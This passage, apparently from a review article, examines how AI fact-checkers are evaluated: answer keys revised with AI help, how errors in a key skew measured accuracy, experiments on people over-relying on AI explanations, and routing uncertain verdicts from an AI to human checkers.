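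As with planted bugs in code, these errors may be harder or easier to spot than natural ones. The researchers modelled them on mistakes that AI systems had made in a pilot, and checked each by hand. For one error, they changed "about one per 1,000 bacterial cells" to one in 300. The new number looks plausible, so a checker would have to open the source to notice the change. When the researchers later revealed the hidden claims, the specialists confirmed 99.3% of the labels, so bad labels don't explain the low score.

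In each of three more rounds, an AI agent checked the same sentences and gave its reasons and evidence wherever its verdict differed from the current answer key. The specialist compared these with the reasons already on record and changed the label if the AI's case was stronger. Huang and colleagues call this "audit-then-score", because they score the AI only after the audit has updated the key.

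| Round | AI agent that the specialists audited | Hidden claims right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents, a general-purpose agent, with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checker, with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% |

A breakdown whose totals match the first audit suggests that the specialists weren't just copying the agent. The agent was right on about 73% of the hidden claims, and the specialists were right on 80% after auditing it, more than either had managed alone. The specialists changed their minds four times out of five when they had been wrong and the agent was right, and kept their answers about five times out of six when they had been right and the agent was wrong.

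The improvement can't all be credited to the AI, because the specialists were also rechecking sentences they had already studied. A second group that rechecked its work without AI would have shown how much of the improvement came from rechecking alone.

### Can a key revised with AI help still judge AI?

DeepFact-Eval helped write the answer key in the last two rounds. Its GPT-4.1 version then scored 83.4% accuracy against the finished key, compared with 69.1% for the best rival. Some of that lead could come from the key reflecting DeepFact-Eval's own tendencies.

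Some evidence supports this worry. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts on subjective questions, and some of them saw a language model's suggestions. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. The model scored far higher when the researchers graded it against these labels than against labels from people working alone. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, was up to 0.56 higher on some categories.

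Huang and colleagues reply that the hidden claims guard against this. They settled the answers to these claims before the audits began, so accuracy on them should fall if specialists start adopting an AI's mistakes. Instead, it rose in every round. The specialists also gave their own verdicts first and weren't told how good each agent was. In future versions, AI agents will do most of the auditing, and the researchers plan to bring human experts back once updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

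This answer works well for the claims in the hidden set, which are planted errors and narrow statements with a clear citation. It is weaker for broad or disputed claims. Nobody knows in advance whether those are accurate, so they can't be used as hidden tests, and an answer key could drift towards an AI's view of them without affecting the hidden score.

The procedure also misses errors that the specialist and the agent share, because only a disagreement starts an audit. In the breakdown above, both were wrong on 11.2% of the hidden claims, and the audit corrected none of them.

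The same bias affects attempts to clean up older keys, because re-examining only the claims where the AI and the key disagree can raise the AI's score but never lower it. DeepFact-Eval matched the SciFact key on 84.6% of 188 claims. Huang and colleagues re-examined the 29 mismatches and decided that in 12 the cited abstract didn't justify the key's label. Experts could settle only ten of the other 17, and sided with the AI on four. The researchers applied that rate to the seven unsettled cases and estimated the AI's accuracy at 94.7%. SciFact does contain bad labels. One marks as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer, although the abstract reports no convincing link only for common variants.

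### The arithmetic of a flawed key

Suppose verdicts are yes or no, a checker is truly right on a share *a* of sentences, and the answer key is wrong on a share *e*. If their errors are independent, the checker matches the key when both are right, which happens a(1−e) of the time, and when both are wrong, which happens (1−a)e of the time. Two wrong verdicts on the same sentence always match because only one wrong verdict is possible.

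measured accuracy = a(1−e) + (1−a)e

A checker who is right 91.3% of the time scores about 87.2% against an answer key that is 5% wrong (0.913 × 0.95 + 0.087 × 0.05). A perfect checker would score 95%. Errors in the key also multiply the gap between checkers by 1 − 2e, where e is the key's error rate, so a true gap of 10 points shows up as 9.

An error rate of 5% is plausible for a carefully made answer key. If the two annotators in the VeriScore audit made independent errors at the same rate, the formula implies that each was wrong on about 13% of the claims. A majority vote of three such annotators would be wrong on 4% to 5% of them.

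Independent errors make every checker who beats a coin toss look worse than they are, but usually leave the ranking alone. Shared errors can reverse it. Let *s* be the share of sentences on which the checker and the key are both wrong. Then, whatever the pattern of errors:

measured accuracy = a − e + 2s

An answer key with errors overstates the accuracy of a checker who shares more than half of them. Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of sentences. An AI that is truly right 88% of the time would score 84.2% if its errors were independent of the key's, but 93% if it made all of the key's errors too. A person who is truly right 91.3% of the time, including on every sentence the key gets wrong, would score 86.3%, because those correct verdicts would count as mistakes. That is almost 7 points below the AI that shares the key's errors, even though the person is more accurate.

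The AI and the people who write the key can make the same mistakes without copying each other. If both trust the first plausible page in the search results, both will be wrong whenever that page is wrong. They also tend to misjudge the same difficult sentences. To find these shared errors, researchers have to re-check some of the sentences on which the AI and the key agree.

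## How evidence and explanations change a checker's judgement

A checker over-relies on an AI by following it when it is wrong, and under-relies on it by failing to follow it when it is right. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues measure over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). This is easy to calculate, but it includes cases where people would have made the same mistake alone. A stricter definition is that people do worse with the AI than without it, which researchers can only show if another group judges the same claims unaided.

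A checker can over-rely on an AI assistant without raising the false-accept rate (the share of wrong claims passed as correct). This happens when the assistant calls a true claim false and the checker agrees. When people judge an AI's own answers, however, accepting a wrong one raises both over-reliance and the false-accept rate.

### ChatGPT's explanations and Wikipedia's text

Many later studies build on an experiment in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023; published at a conference in 2024). The researchers recruited 80 people online, 16 for each of five versions of the experiment. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. Other crowdworkers had written the claims from Wikipedia and tried to make them hard to judge. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

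One group saw only the claim. A second also saw the ten most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia. A third saw the claim and a short explanation, including a verdict, that ChatGPT had written from those paragraphs. The fourth saw two ChatGPT explanations, one for the claim and one against it. The fifth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation shown to the third group.

People got 59% of the claims right unaided, 73% with the Wikipedia passages and 74% with ChatGPT's explanation. They took 1.01 minutes per claim with the explanation and 2.53 with the passages. But ChatGPT's own verdicts were right on 78% of the claims, so people would have scored slightly higher by agreeing with it every time.

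Si and colleagues then separated the claims ChatGPT had judged correctly from those it had got wrong. The table shows people's accuracy on each group. The overall figures marked "about" are weighted averages of the other two columns.

| Help | All claims | Where ChatGPT was right | Where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
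| Explanations for and against | about 69% | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and ordinary explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% |

People who read passages and people who read explanations scored almost the same overall, but they made different mistakes. Where ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation got 35% right, which is worse than guessing and 14 points worse than people with no help. This is over-reliance in the strict sense. People who read explanations both for and against the claim showed under-reliance. They went wrong on 27% of the claims that ChatGPT had judged correctly, compared with 13% for people who read the ordinary explanation.

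The 35% figure comes from only about 70 judgements, because each of the 16 people saw four or five wrong explanations. Missing evidence also made the passages less helpful on the claims with wrong explanations. For nearly a fifth of all the claims, the ten paragraphs lacked some of the evidence needed for a verdict, and ChatGPT's accuracy on those was 67.6%, compared with 80.4% on the rest. The people read the same paragraphs as ChatGPT, so evidence missed by the search was likely to mislead both.

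### What later experiments changed

Because ChatGPT's explanations included its verdict, Si and colleagues couldn't tell whether people were following the verdict or the reasons. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions each, with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

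Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Agreement rose from 67.2% to 78.2% on right answers and from 78.2% to 82.8% on wrong ones. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly:

- 21.8% of the time with the bare answer
- 17.2% with an explanation only
- 31.8% with sources only
- 23.1% with an explanation and sources.

This confirms the direction of the earlier result, but the explanation itself caused only a small harm, under 5 points. The bare answer probably caused most of the harm. It is hard to say how much, because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. Most people were therefore already inclined towards the wrong answer, so a figure like 17.2% should not be taken as typical of ordinary questions.

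Overall accuracy would again have been misleading, because it rose from 44.5% with the bare answer to 47.7% with an explanation even though people got worse at judging wrong answers. The gain on right answers outweighed that loss. Accuracy was higher with sources, at 52.6%, even though most people never opened one. When people had sources for a wrong answer, they judged it correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened one and 24.2% if they didn't. Some of that gap may exist because more careful people open more links.

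Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian science agency CSIRO, tested a task closer to office work. An AI had filled in a table from three news articles about threatened animals, with details such as where a study took place and what it found. People marked each entry as correct or incorrect. The researchers had replaced an average of 30% of the entries with plausible errors generated by the AI. One group of 54 could read the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the entry, and a third saw only an AI's explanation.

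The accuracy, acceptance and time figures below come from their results. The other two columns follow by arithmetic. If *h* is the share of right entries that people accept and *f* is the false-accept rate, then:

acceptance = 0.7h + 0.3f

accuracy = 0.7h + 0.3(1 − f)

Subtracting one from the other gives f = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6.

| Help | Accuracy | Entries accepted | Seconds per entry | False-accept rate | Right entries rejected |
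|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 71.5% | 45.8 | 26% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 83.1% | 64.7% | 33.0 | 19% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 80.8% | 86.5% | 25.4 | 60% | 2% |

The differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, but people who read the explanation accepted about three times as many errors as those who read the paragraphs. They made up for most of this by hardly ever rejecting a correct entry, while people who read the paragraphs rejected about one correct entry in six. Irons and colleagues suggest that people preferred to reject an entry when three paragraphs weren't enough to confirm it.

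The kind of help that makes people most accurate therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. If these rates stayed the same and only 10% of the entries were wrong, people with the explanation would score about 92%, compared with 89% for those with the full article and 84% for those with the paragraphs. If half of the entries were wrong, people with the explanation would score lowest, at 69%, compared with 82% for each of the other groups. An explanation can therefore look helpful in an experiment with few errors even though people who read it miss most of them.

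The 60% figure needs careful interpretation because Irons and colleagues told the explaining AI to justify every entry, including the wrong ones. Sometimes it explained why an entry was wrong instead, and they kept those explanations. But they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. An AI that had really checked the entries would presumably have defended fewer of the errors. Participants in this group also couldn't open the article, so they lost the evidence when they gained the explanation.

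In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave all 208 participants eight claims from fact-checking websites, with an AI's verdict and two evidence documents they could open in the same window. People relied on the AI's wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time when it explained its verdict and 35.5% when it gave no explanation. A third group, who saw an explanation of why the AI was uncertain, relied on them 32.1% of the time. None of these differences was statistically significant.

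Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations needn't lead to over-reliance when people can easily reach the evidence. They may be right, but the 4-point rise is about the same as the one Kim and colleagues found, and with 69 people in each of those two groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size. People also faced a different choice, because they could either use the AI's verdict or "do more research", which let them express doubt without working out the answer.

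People read less when they were given explanations. In the group with no explanation, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups.

### When people have no way to check

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people to judge AI answers to problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they knew some maths, physics and chemistry, but usually not enough to solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and half of those answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

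Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw one of these: the model's reasoning trace (the working it writes before it answers), a summary of that trace, an explanation of why the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer. A different model wrote the explanations and arguments after the answer was fixed.

Palod and colleagues' main measure is "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. When people saw only the answer, they accepted 57.3% of answers, and 47.3% of those they accepted were wrong. Half of all the answers were wrong, so the false-accept rate, the share of wrong answers that people accepted, was 0.573 × 0.473 / 0.5, or 54%.

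| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 60% | 6 |
| Explanation in favour | 58% | 74% | 16 |
| Reasoning trace | 54% | 75% | 21 |
| Summary of the trace | 51% | 66% | 15 |
| Arguments on both sides | 47% | 68% | 21 |

The paper's results do not support its main claim very well, which is that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the reasoning trace accepted far more right answers than people who saw the answer alone, but no more wrong ones. They were as good at telling the two apart as people who saw arguments on both sides. False trust was 47.3% with no explanation and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other groups.

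The groups were also too small to support firm conclusions about wrong answers. Each figure in that column is based on about 100 judgements. Even if all the judgements were independent, the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about 14 points, so neither the rise from 54% to 58% nor the fall to 47% can be distinguished from chance. The rise in right answers accepted, from 60% to 75% with the trace, is only just outside that margin, and the real margin is wider because judgements by the same person tend to be similar.

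Explanations probably made people accept more right answers, but the experiment seems too small to show how they affected the acceptance of wrong ones. The answers still aren't safe to use, since people in every group accepted about half of the wrong ones.

In both this experiment and the one by Irons and colleagues, people who had only an explanation accepted close to 60% of the wrong answers. In one experiment, the comparison group could read the article and accepted 26% of the errors. In the other, the comparison group saw an exam answer with no explanation and accepted 54%. Explanations may do most of their harm when they replace evidence people could have used, and much less when people had no evidence to begin with.

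### Why people follow wrong explanations

Vasconcelos and colleagues think people over-rely on AI to save effort. Checking an explanation can be almost as much work as doing the task, so people weigh that work against the chance that the AI is wrong. To test this, they asked people to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some versions highlighted the AI's route on the maze. If the AI had chosen the wrong exit, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could see the mistake.

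The highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were slow to follow and did no better than an answer with no explanation. Raising the bonus for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance. In a small follow-up with 15 people, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer.

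These results are good evidence that effort matters when a reliable check exists. Mazes always have one, because anyone can see whether a route goes through a wall. But nothing in a false sentence about Neptune's moons shows that it is false, and reading the explanation more carefully may not reveal the error. A lack of effort also can't easily explain why people in Si and colleagues' experiment did badly when they had both the passages and an explanation. They spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, slightly longer than people with the passages alone, but judged only 43% of claims correctly when ChatGPT was wrong.

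Another possibility is that people take fluent, detailed writing as a sign that the answer is true. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of explanation length. People saw an AI's answers to exam or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each was right. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers than shorter ones did, and short explanations made them more confident than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

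Long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability as the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, a negligible difference. People did respond to how sure the AI sounded, and an explanation that began "I am not sure" made them less confident even when the answer was right.

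If polished writing were the main cause of over-reliance, more persuasive explanations should increase it. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Their 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned above a certain income. GPT-4o gave them a prediction, either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

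People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, but the extremely persuasive style didn't raise this further. Accuracy was about the same in every group. In a later, exploratory analysis, much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. So having an explanation seems to matter more than how forceful it is. But the extreme style included exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off. People also learned the right answer after every decision, so they had many chances to notice that the AI was unreliable.

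The remaining explanation is that people often have no independent reason to doubt the AI. Some of Si and colleagues' participants wrote that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. When participants who had only the explanation correctly overruled a wrong one, 40.7% of their reasons were that it contradicted itself. In the group that also had passages, 63.5% of the reasons came from the passages.

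Kim and colleagues similarly found that people overruled Theta's wrong answers more often when the explanation contradicted itself (30.3% of the time) than when it was consistent (16.7%). For example, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil at about 213 million people and the continent at about 430 million. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so part of the gap could come from the questions. People still accepted the answers with contradictory explanations nearly 70% of the time, although a rough division was enough to spot the problem in the Brazil example.

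Knowledge also made a large difference in Palod and colleagues' study. When shown only the answer, people who said they already knew how to solve the problem judged 80% of answers correctly, compared with 46.7% for those who said they couldn't solve it. Both groups had the same bonus and neither saw an explanation, so fluent writing can't account for the gap.

Doubting the AI doesn't always help, though. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants chose the AI's answer to multiple-choice questions 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. Telling these participants to be more sceptical would probably have lowered their scores.

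Lack of knowledge or evidence seems to best explain the largest differences, such as the one between the false-accept rates of 60% and 19% implied by Irons and colleagues' results. Effort helps explain why people don't always use the evidence they have. Length and confidence probably matter most when people have little else to judge by, as in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. But no single experiment here varied pay, evidence and writing style on the same claims, so their effects can't be compared directly.

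A wrong explanation can mislead checkers even when they also have the evidence. When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation to the evidence lowered checkers' accuracy from 54% to 43% in Si and colleagues' experiment and from 31.8% to 23.1% in Kim and colleagues'. If the aim is to catch errors, it may be better to show checkers the evidence first and the AI's view later, or not at all.

### Arguments on both sides

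Showing people the case for and against a claim is an obvious remedy for one-sided explanations. In the simplest form, the AI writes one argument for each side, without the replies of a multi-round debate. Experiments by Si and colleagues and by Palod and colleagues found that this helped people resist wrong answers but also made them reject more right ones.

Compared with a one-sided explanation, two-sided arguments raised accuracy by 21 points where ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 14 where it was right. If *w* is the share of claims that the AI gets wrong, the two effects balance when:

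21w = 14(1 − w)

This gives w = 0.4, so two-sided arguments improve overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than 40% of the time. The same calculation for Palod and colleagues' exam answers gives about 36%. Both figures are rough because the groups were small, but they are surprisingly close for such different tasks. They help explain why two-sided arguments look better in Palod and colleagues' experiment, where half of the answers were wrong, than in Si and colleagues', where 22% of ChatGPT's verdicts were wrong.

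Two-sided arguments work partly because the AI is bad at defending the wrong side. ChatGPT sometimes failed to follow its instructions and gave the same verdict in both explanations, and agreement between the two sides made up 26.9% of the reasons people gave for their judgements. The case for the wrong side was also weak on one of the exam problems, an integral that DeepSeek R1 had solved correctly. It consisted mostly of mistakes that somebody might have made, such as forgetting a factor of a half. It contained no actual error from the solution, which was a hint that the answer was right.

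A model that argues well for either side would remove these hints, and even ChatGPT sometimes did so. One false claim was that Joe Torre, a former manager of the New York Yankees, had the third-most wins of any manager in baseball history. The explanation in favour repeated that he ranked third and cited Wikipedia, while the explanation against ranked him fifth. Both sounded equally sure, and some people chose the wrong one. Without the Wikipedia page, they had little basis for choosing except which explanation seemed more convincing.

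The trade-off gets worse as fact-checking models improve. The AI that Jain and colleagues used matched their answer key on 87.7% of sentences. If two-sided arguments had the same effects with that AI as in Si and colleagues' experiment, they would lower overall accuracy by almost 10 percentage points. They would be worth using only if following a wrong verdict were nearly five times as bad as overruling a right one.

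## Dividing the checking between people and AI

When an AI has already checked a set of claims, its verdicts can stand where they are probably right, and people can spend their time on the rest. The aim is complementarity, which means that people and AI together are more accurate than either alone. If an AI is right 88% of the time and people are right 75% of the time, a team that is right 85% of the time does better than people alone but falls short of this aim, because the AI alone is more accurate.

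*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. A summary by MIT Sloan, the researchers' business school, lists exceptions, including tasks on which people outperformed the AI. Most of these experiments predate today's language models, but that exception still matters for fact-checking, because an AI that is better than people overall can be worse on some claims. People can add something if researchers can tell in advance which claims those are.

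### Routing by confidence

In confidence-based routing, which papers often call hybridization, researchers keep the AI's verdict when its confidence is above a chosen threshold and use people's verdicts otherwise.

The AI should be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. Of the verdicts it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% should be right. Its confidence also has to be lower on wrong verdicts than on right ones. An AI that is right 88% of the time could report 88% confidence in every verdict and be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for finding its mistakes. People also have to do better than the AI on the claims where its confidence is low, or routing those claims to them won't improve accuracy.

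### The Google DeepMind experiment

In a paper first released in October 2025, Jain and colleagues tested routing on their 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Their AI checker was the version of Gemini 1.5 Pro from the strawberry example. It split each sentence into claims, searched for evidence for and against each claim, selected quotations, explained what they showed and gave its verdicts. Software checked that the quotations matched the search results word for word.

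The researchers measured the AI's confidence by running the whole check 50 times for each sentence, rather than asking the AI how sure it was. They threw out attempts that broke the formatting rules, which left about 33. The most common verdict became the AI's verdict, and the share of attempts that agreed with it became its confidence. For example, if 20 out of 33 attempts gave "accurate", the confidence was 61%. Confidence couldn't fall below 50%, because in practice the AI chose only between "accurate" and "inaccurate".

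Alone, the AI had scored 87.7%, and a majority vote of about five or six raters per sentence had scored 80.6%. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the same vote and does not explain the difference. The AI was ahead either way.)

Jain and colleagues then set the threshold at 62%, keeping the AI's verdict when its confidence was higher and using the majority vote otherwise. This combination scored 89.3%, a statistically significant improvement on the AI alone.

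### Where the extra accuracy comes from

The threshold sent 280 sentences to people, 14.6% of the total. On those sentences the AI scored 60.5% and the majority vote scored 71.3%. People found them harder than the rest too, but the AI's accuracy fell much further. The gain is the share of sentences sent to people multiplied by their lead on those sentences:

0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 0.146 × 10.8 ≈ 1.6 points

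87.7 + 1.6 = 89.3%

This calculation doesn't use people's overall score, so they could do much worse than the AI on the other 1,638 sentences without affecting the result.

A gain of 1.6 points means about 30 more sentences judged correctly. Raters in this wave gave about 25 verdicts an hour, so collecting five or six verdicts on each of the 280 sentences would take roughly 60 hours, or two hours for each additional correct judgment. Having people check all 1,918 sentences would take around 420 hours and give a worse result than the AI alone.

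In a later wave, people saw the AI's search results and selected quotations. Their majority vote scored 84.5% on the same 280 sentences:

0.146 × (84.5 − 60.5) = 0.146 × 24.0 ≈ 3.5 points

That brings the total to 91.2%, which matches the reported 91.3% apart from rounding.

Routing also limits how much people can improve accuracy. The AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, but only about 111 of those were among the 280 that people saw. The AI's confidence was above the threshold on the other 125, so nobody had a chance to correct them. Even perfect human checkers would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. A higher threshold would send people more of the AI's mistakes, but also more correct verdicts that they could wrongly overturn. With unassisted people, the advantage over the AI alone disappeared at a threshold of about 74%.

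Someone who publishes the AI's verdicts may care more about those unseen mistakes than about the total. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a method for such cases. Experts evaluate some of the AI's answers, and the organisation uses their evaluations to automate as much work as it can while keeping the error rate among released answers below a limit. With Jain and colleagues' threshold, that error rate was nearly 8%.

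### What to show the people

After routing, people get the sentences on which the AI's advice is worst. The advice was wrong on 39.5% of these 280 sentences, compared with 12.3% of all the sentences. Jain and colleagues wanted to know whether such an unreliable assistant could still help.

About 72 people took part in each of the ten versions of the experiment. The table gives the average accuracy of individuals, not majority votes, in three of the groups. The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row and does not appear in the paper.

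| Shown to the checker | All 280 sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Only search results with quotations significantly improved overall accuracy. Search results alone made almost no difference (68.7% accuracy). People shown two AI reports arguing for opposite verdicts scored lowest (64.9%), though not significantly below people with no help. The other five groups saw combinations of reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, and none was significantly more or less accurate than people with no help.

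Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped people a lot when the AI was right and hurt them by slightly more than that when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, people who saw both did worse than people who had no help, which is over-reliance in the strict sense. The same happened when people saw a verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning. A verdict on its own did no statistically significant harm.

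These figures may also explain why the best kind of help depends on routing. Adding the reasoning and verdicts to the quotations raised accuracy by about 7 points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 where it was wrong. As with two-sided arguments, the two effects cancel out at a certain AI error rate *w*, here where 19w = 7(1 − w), or about 27%. The AI's error rate on the 280 sentences was well above that, so quotations alone worked better. Its error rate on the full set was well below it, so people who had to check everything might do better with the full report. They still wouldn't beat the AI, since no form of assistance made people more accurate than the AI without routing.

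The evidence that quotations help is weaker than it looks in the table. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between 67.3% and 73.3% about 2% of the time, but the researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help. If none of them had any real effect, at least one comparison would still look this good up to about a fifth of the time. Of the other eight kinds of help, quotations did significantly better than only two, the opposing reports and the verdict with a confidence score. The evidence that wrong reasoning and verdicts do harm is much stronger, because the drop was large and very unlikely to be chance.

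A bonus for accuracy didn't stop people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts from over-relying on them. In three further groups, people could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their verdicts were right. The bonus apparently made people try harder, since unassisted people did better on the sentences the AI had got wrong (67.1%, up from 61.4%). A larger bonus had reduced over-reliance in the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where people always had a reliable way to check. Among people offered a bonus, quotations no longer gave a significant improvement (72.4% against 68.9%).

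People took longer to check each sentence with every kind of assistance than with none, and they took longest when they saw only search results.

### What changed with practice

The 91.3% figure comes from a separate wave of the experiment. Jain and colleagues needed more verdicts per sentence to take a majority vote, so they opened the version with quotations to all previous participants. Many of the 264 people who joined may therefore have been more practised than those whose verdicts produced the 89.3% figure.

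A third wave made it possible to compare practised people with and without help. On the 280 sentences, unassisted individuals now scored 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the ten-group experiment. That is almost the same as the 75.1% that individuals had scored with quotations in the previous wave. Routing still worked, but the help added almost nothing:

| Shown to practised checkers | Accuracy with routing, majority vote |
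|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 90.5% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

The fullest report did harm. On the 280 sentences, individuals who saw it scored 70.0%, significantly below the 74.1% for people with no help.

The quotations therefore don't explain the whole rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. By the third wave, unassisted people had made half of that gain with fewer votes per sentence. Practice may not explain all of their improvement, because people who kept returning may have been better at the task from the start. Whatever the cause, the experiment supports routing more strongly than it supports any particular kind of help. Quotations seem useful for inexperienced checkers, but anyone who hires a stable team would need to retest the help as the team improves.

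### Two weaknesses in the routing result

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it gave one of the highest scores on the same sentences they used to report the result. Some of the gain could come from the threshold happening to suit those sentences. The third wave doesn't rule this out, because it used new verdicts from people but the same sentences, AI verdicts and AI confidence scores.

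Thresholds chosen this way can fail badly when there is little data. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studied routing from a cheap AI judge to an expensive one. Picking the threshold with the best score on about 100 labelled examples carried about a 45% risk that the combination would be more than two points less accurate. A more cautious rule, which allowed for uncertainty in the scores, cut the risk to about 5%. Jain and colleagues had nearly twenty times as many examples, and a range of thresholds beat the AI alone, so their choice of threshold is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

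The answer key is a less obvious problem, because checkers get credit for any mistakes they share with the trained people who wrote it. For each sentence where the AI was right and both groups of people were wrong, correcting the key would shrink the checkers' lead over the AI by two sentences. Without assistance, the checkers led by about 30 sentences on the 280 that the AI was least certain about, so about 15 such errors would erase their lead. That is an error rate of about 5%, which seems plausible. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of the labels by hand and found them very accurate, but they don't report a separate check of these 280. A 5% error rate would not erase the checkers' larger lead with quotations, which was about 67 sentences.

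### Routing in other experiments

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) avoided the threshold problem by running their fact-checking experiment in two stages. In July 2024, 1,501 people judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The researchers always showed them a calibrated version of GPT-4o's estimate of the chance that the statement was true. Participants could search the web, but GPT-4o couldn't.

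The researchers used these results to set the thresholds, then tested the thresholds on different people two months later. Their best rule kept the AI's verdict when its estimate was below 33% or above 69% and sent the rest to people.

| Who gave the verdict | Did people see the AI's estimate? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People, on every statement | No | 68.9% |
| People, on every statement | Yes | 72.3% |
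| AI, on every statement | Not applicable | 73.3% |
| AI where confident, people elsewhere | No | 74.7% |
| AI where confident, people elsewhere | Yes | 74.9% |

Routing beat the AI alone by 1.6 points, the same gain as in Jain and colleagues' first wave. This time the researchers had fixed the rule in advance. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain statements added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. This makes sense because an estimate close to 50% contains very little information.

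People who saw the estimate on every statement still did worse than the AI because they too often overruled it when it was confident and right. Agarwal and colleagues blame overconfidence more than distrust of AI. When people in the first stage were certain that a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, people made the opposite mistake and followed wrong verdicts, possibly because those verdicts often came with reasons or a confidence score. In both cases, keeping people's judgement separate from the AI's verdict worked better. An earlier experiment on radiologists, in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), also found that it was better to give most cases either to a person or to the AI, and only rarely to a person with AI help.

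In a version of the paper revised in August 2026, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which got 86.4% of a sample of the statements right with web search. The best rule would still send 13.9% of the statements to people, but this would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 points, because people would be barely better than the AI on most of those statements. The researchers didn't run a new experiment, so the estimate assumes that people respond to Sol's confidence as they did to GPT-4o's. They also examined 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the answer key and found the key wrong or ambiguous on 12. Sol's true accuracy is therefore probably higher than 86.4%, and people may have even less to add.

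Results on other tasks are mixed. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people worked with two AIs to answer questions. The teams got 81.7% right, compared with about three quarters for the better AI. But Xu and colleagues set their thresholds on separate data and gained only 0.4 points from routing across a range of tasks.

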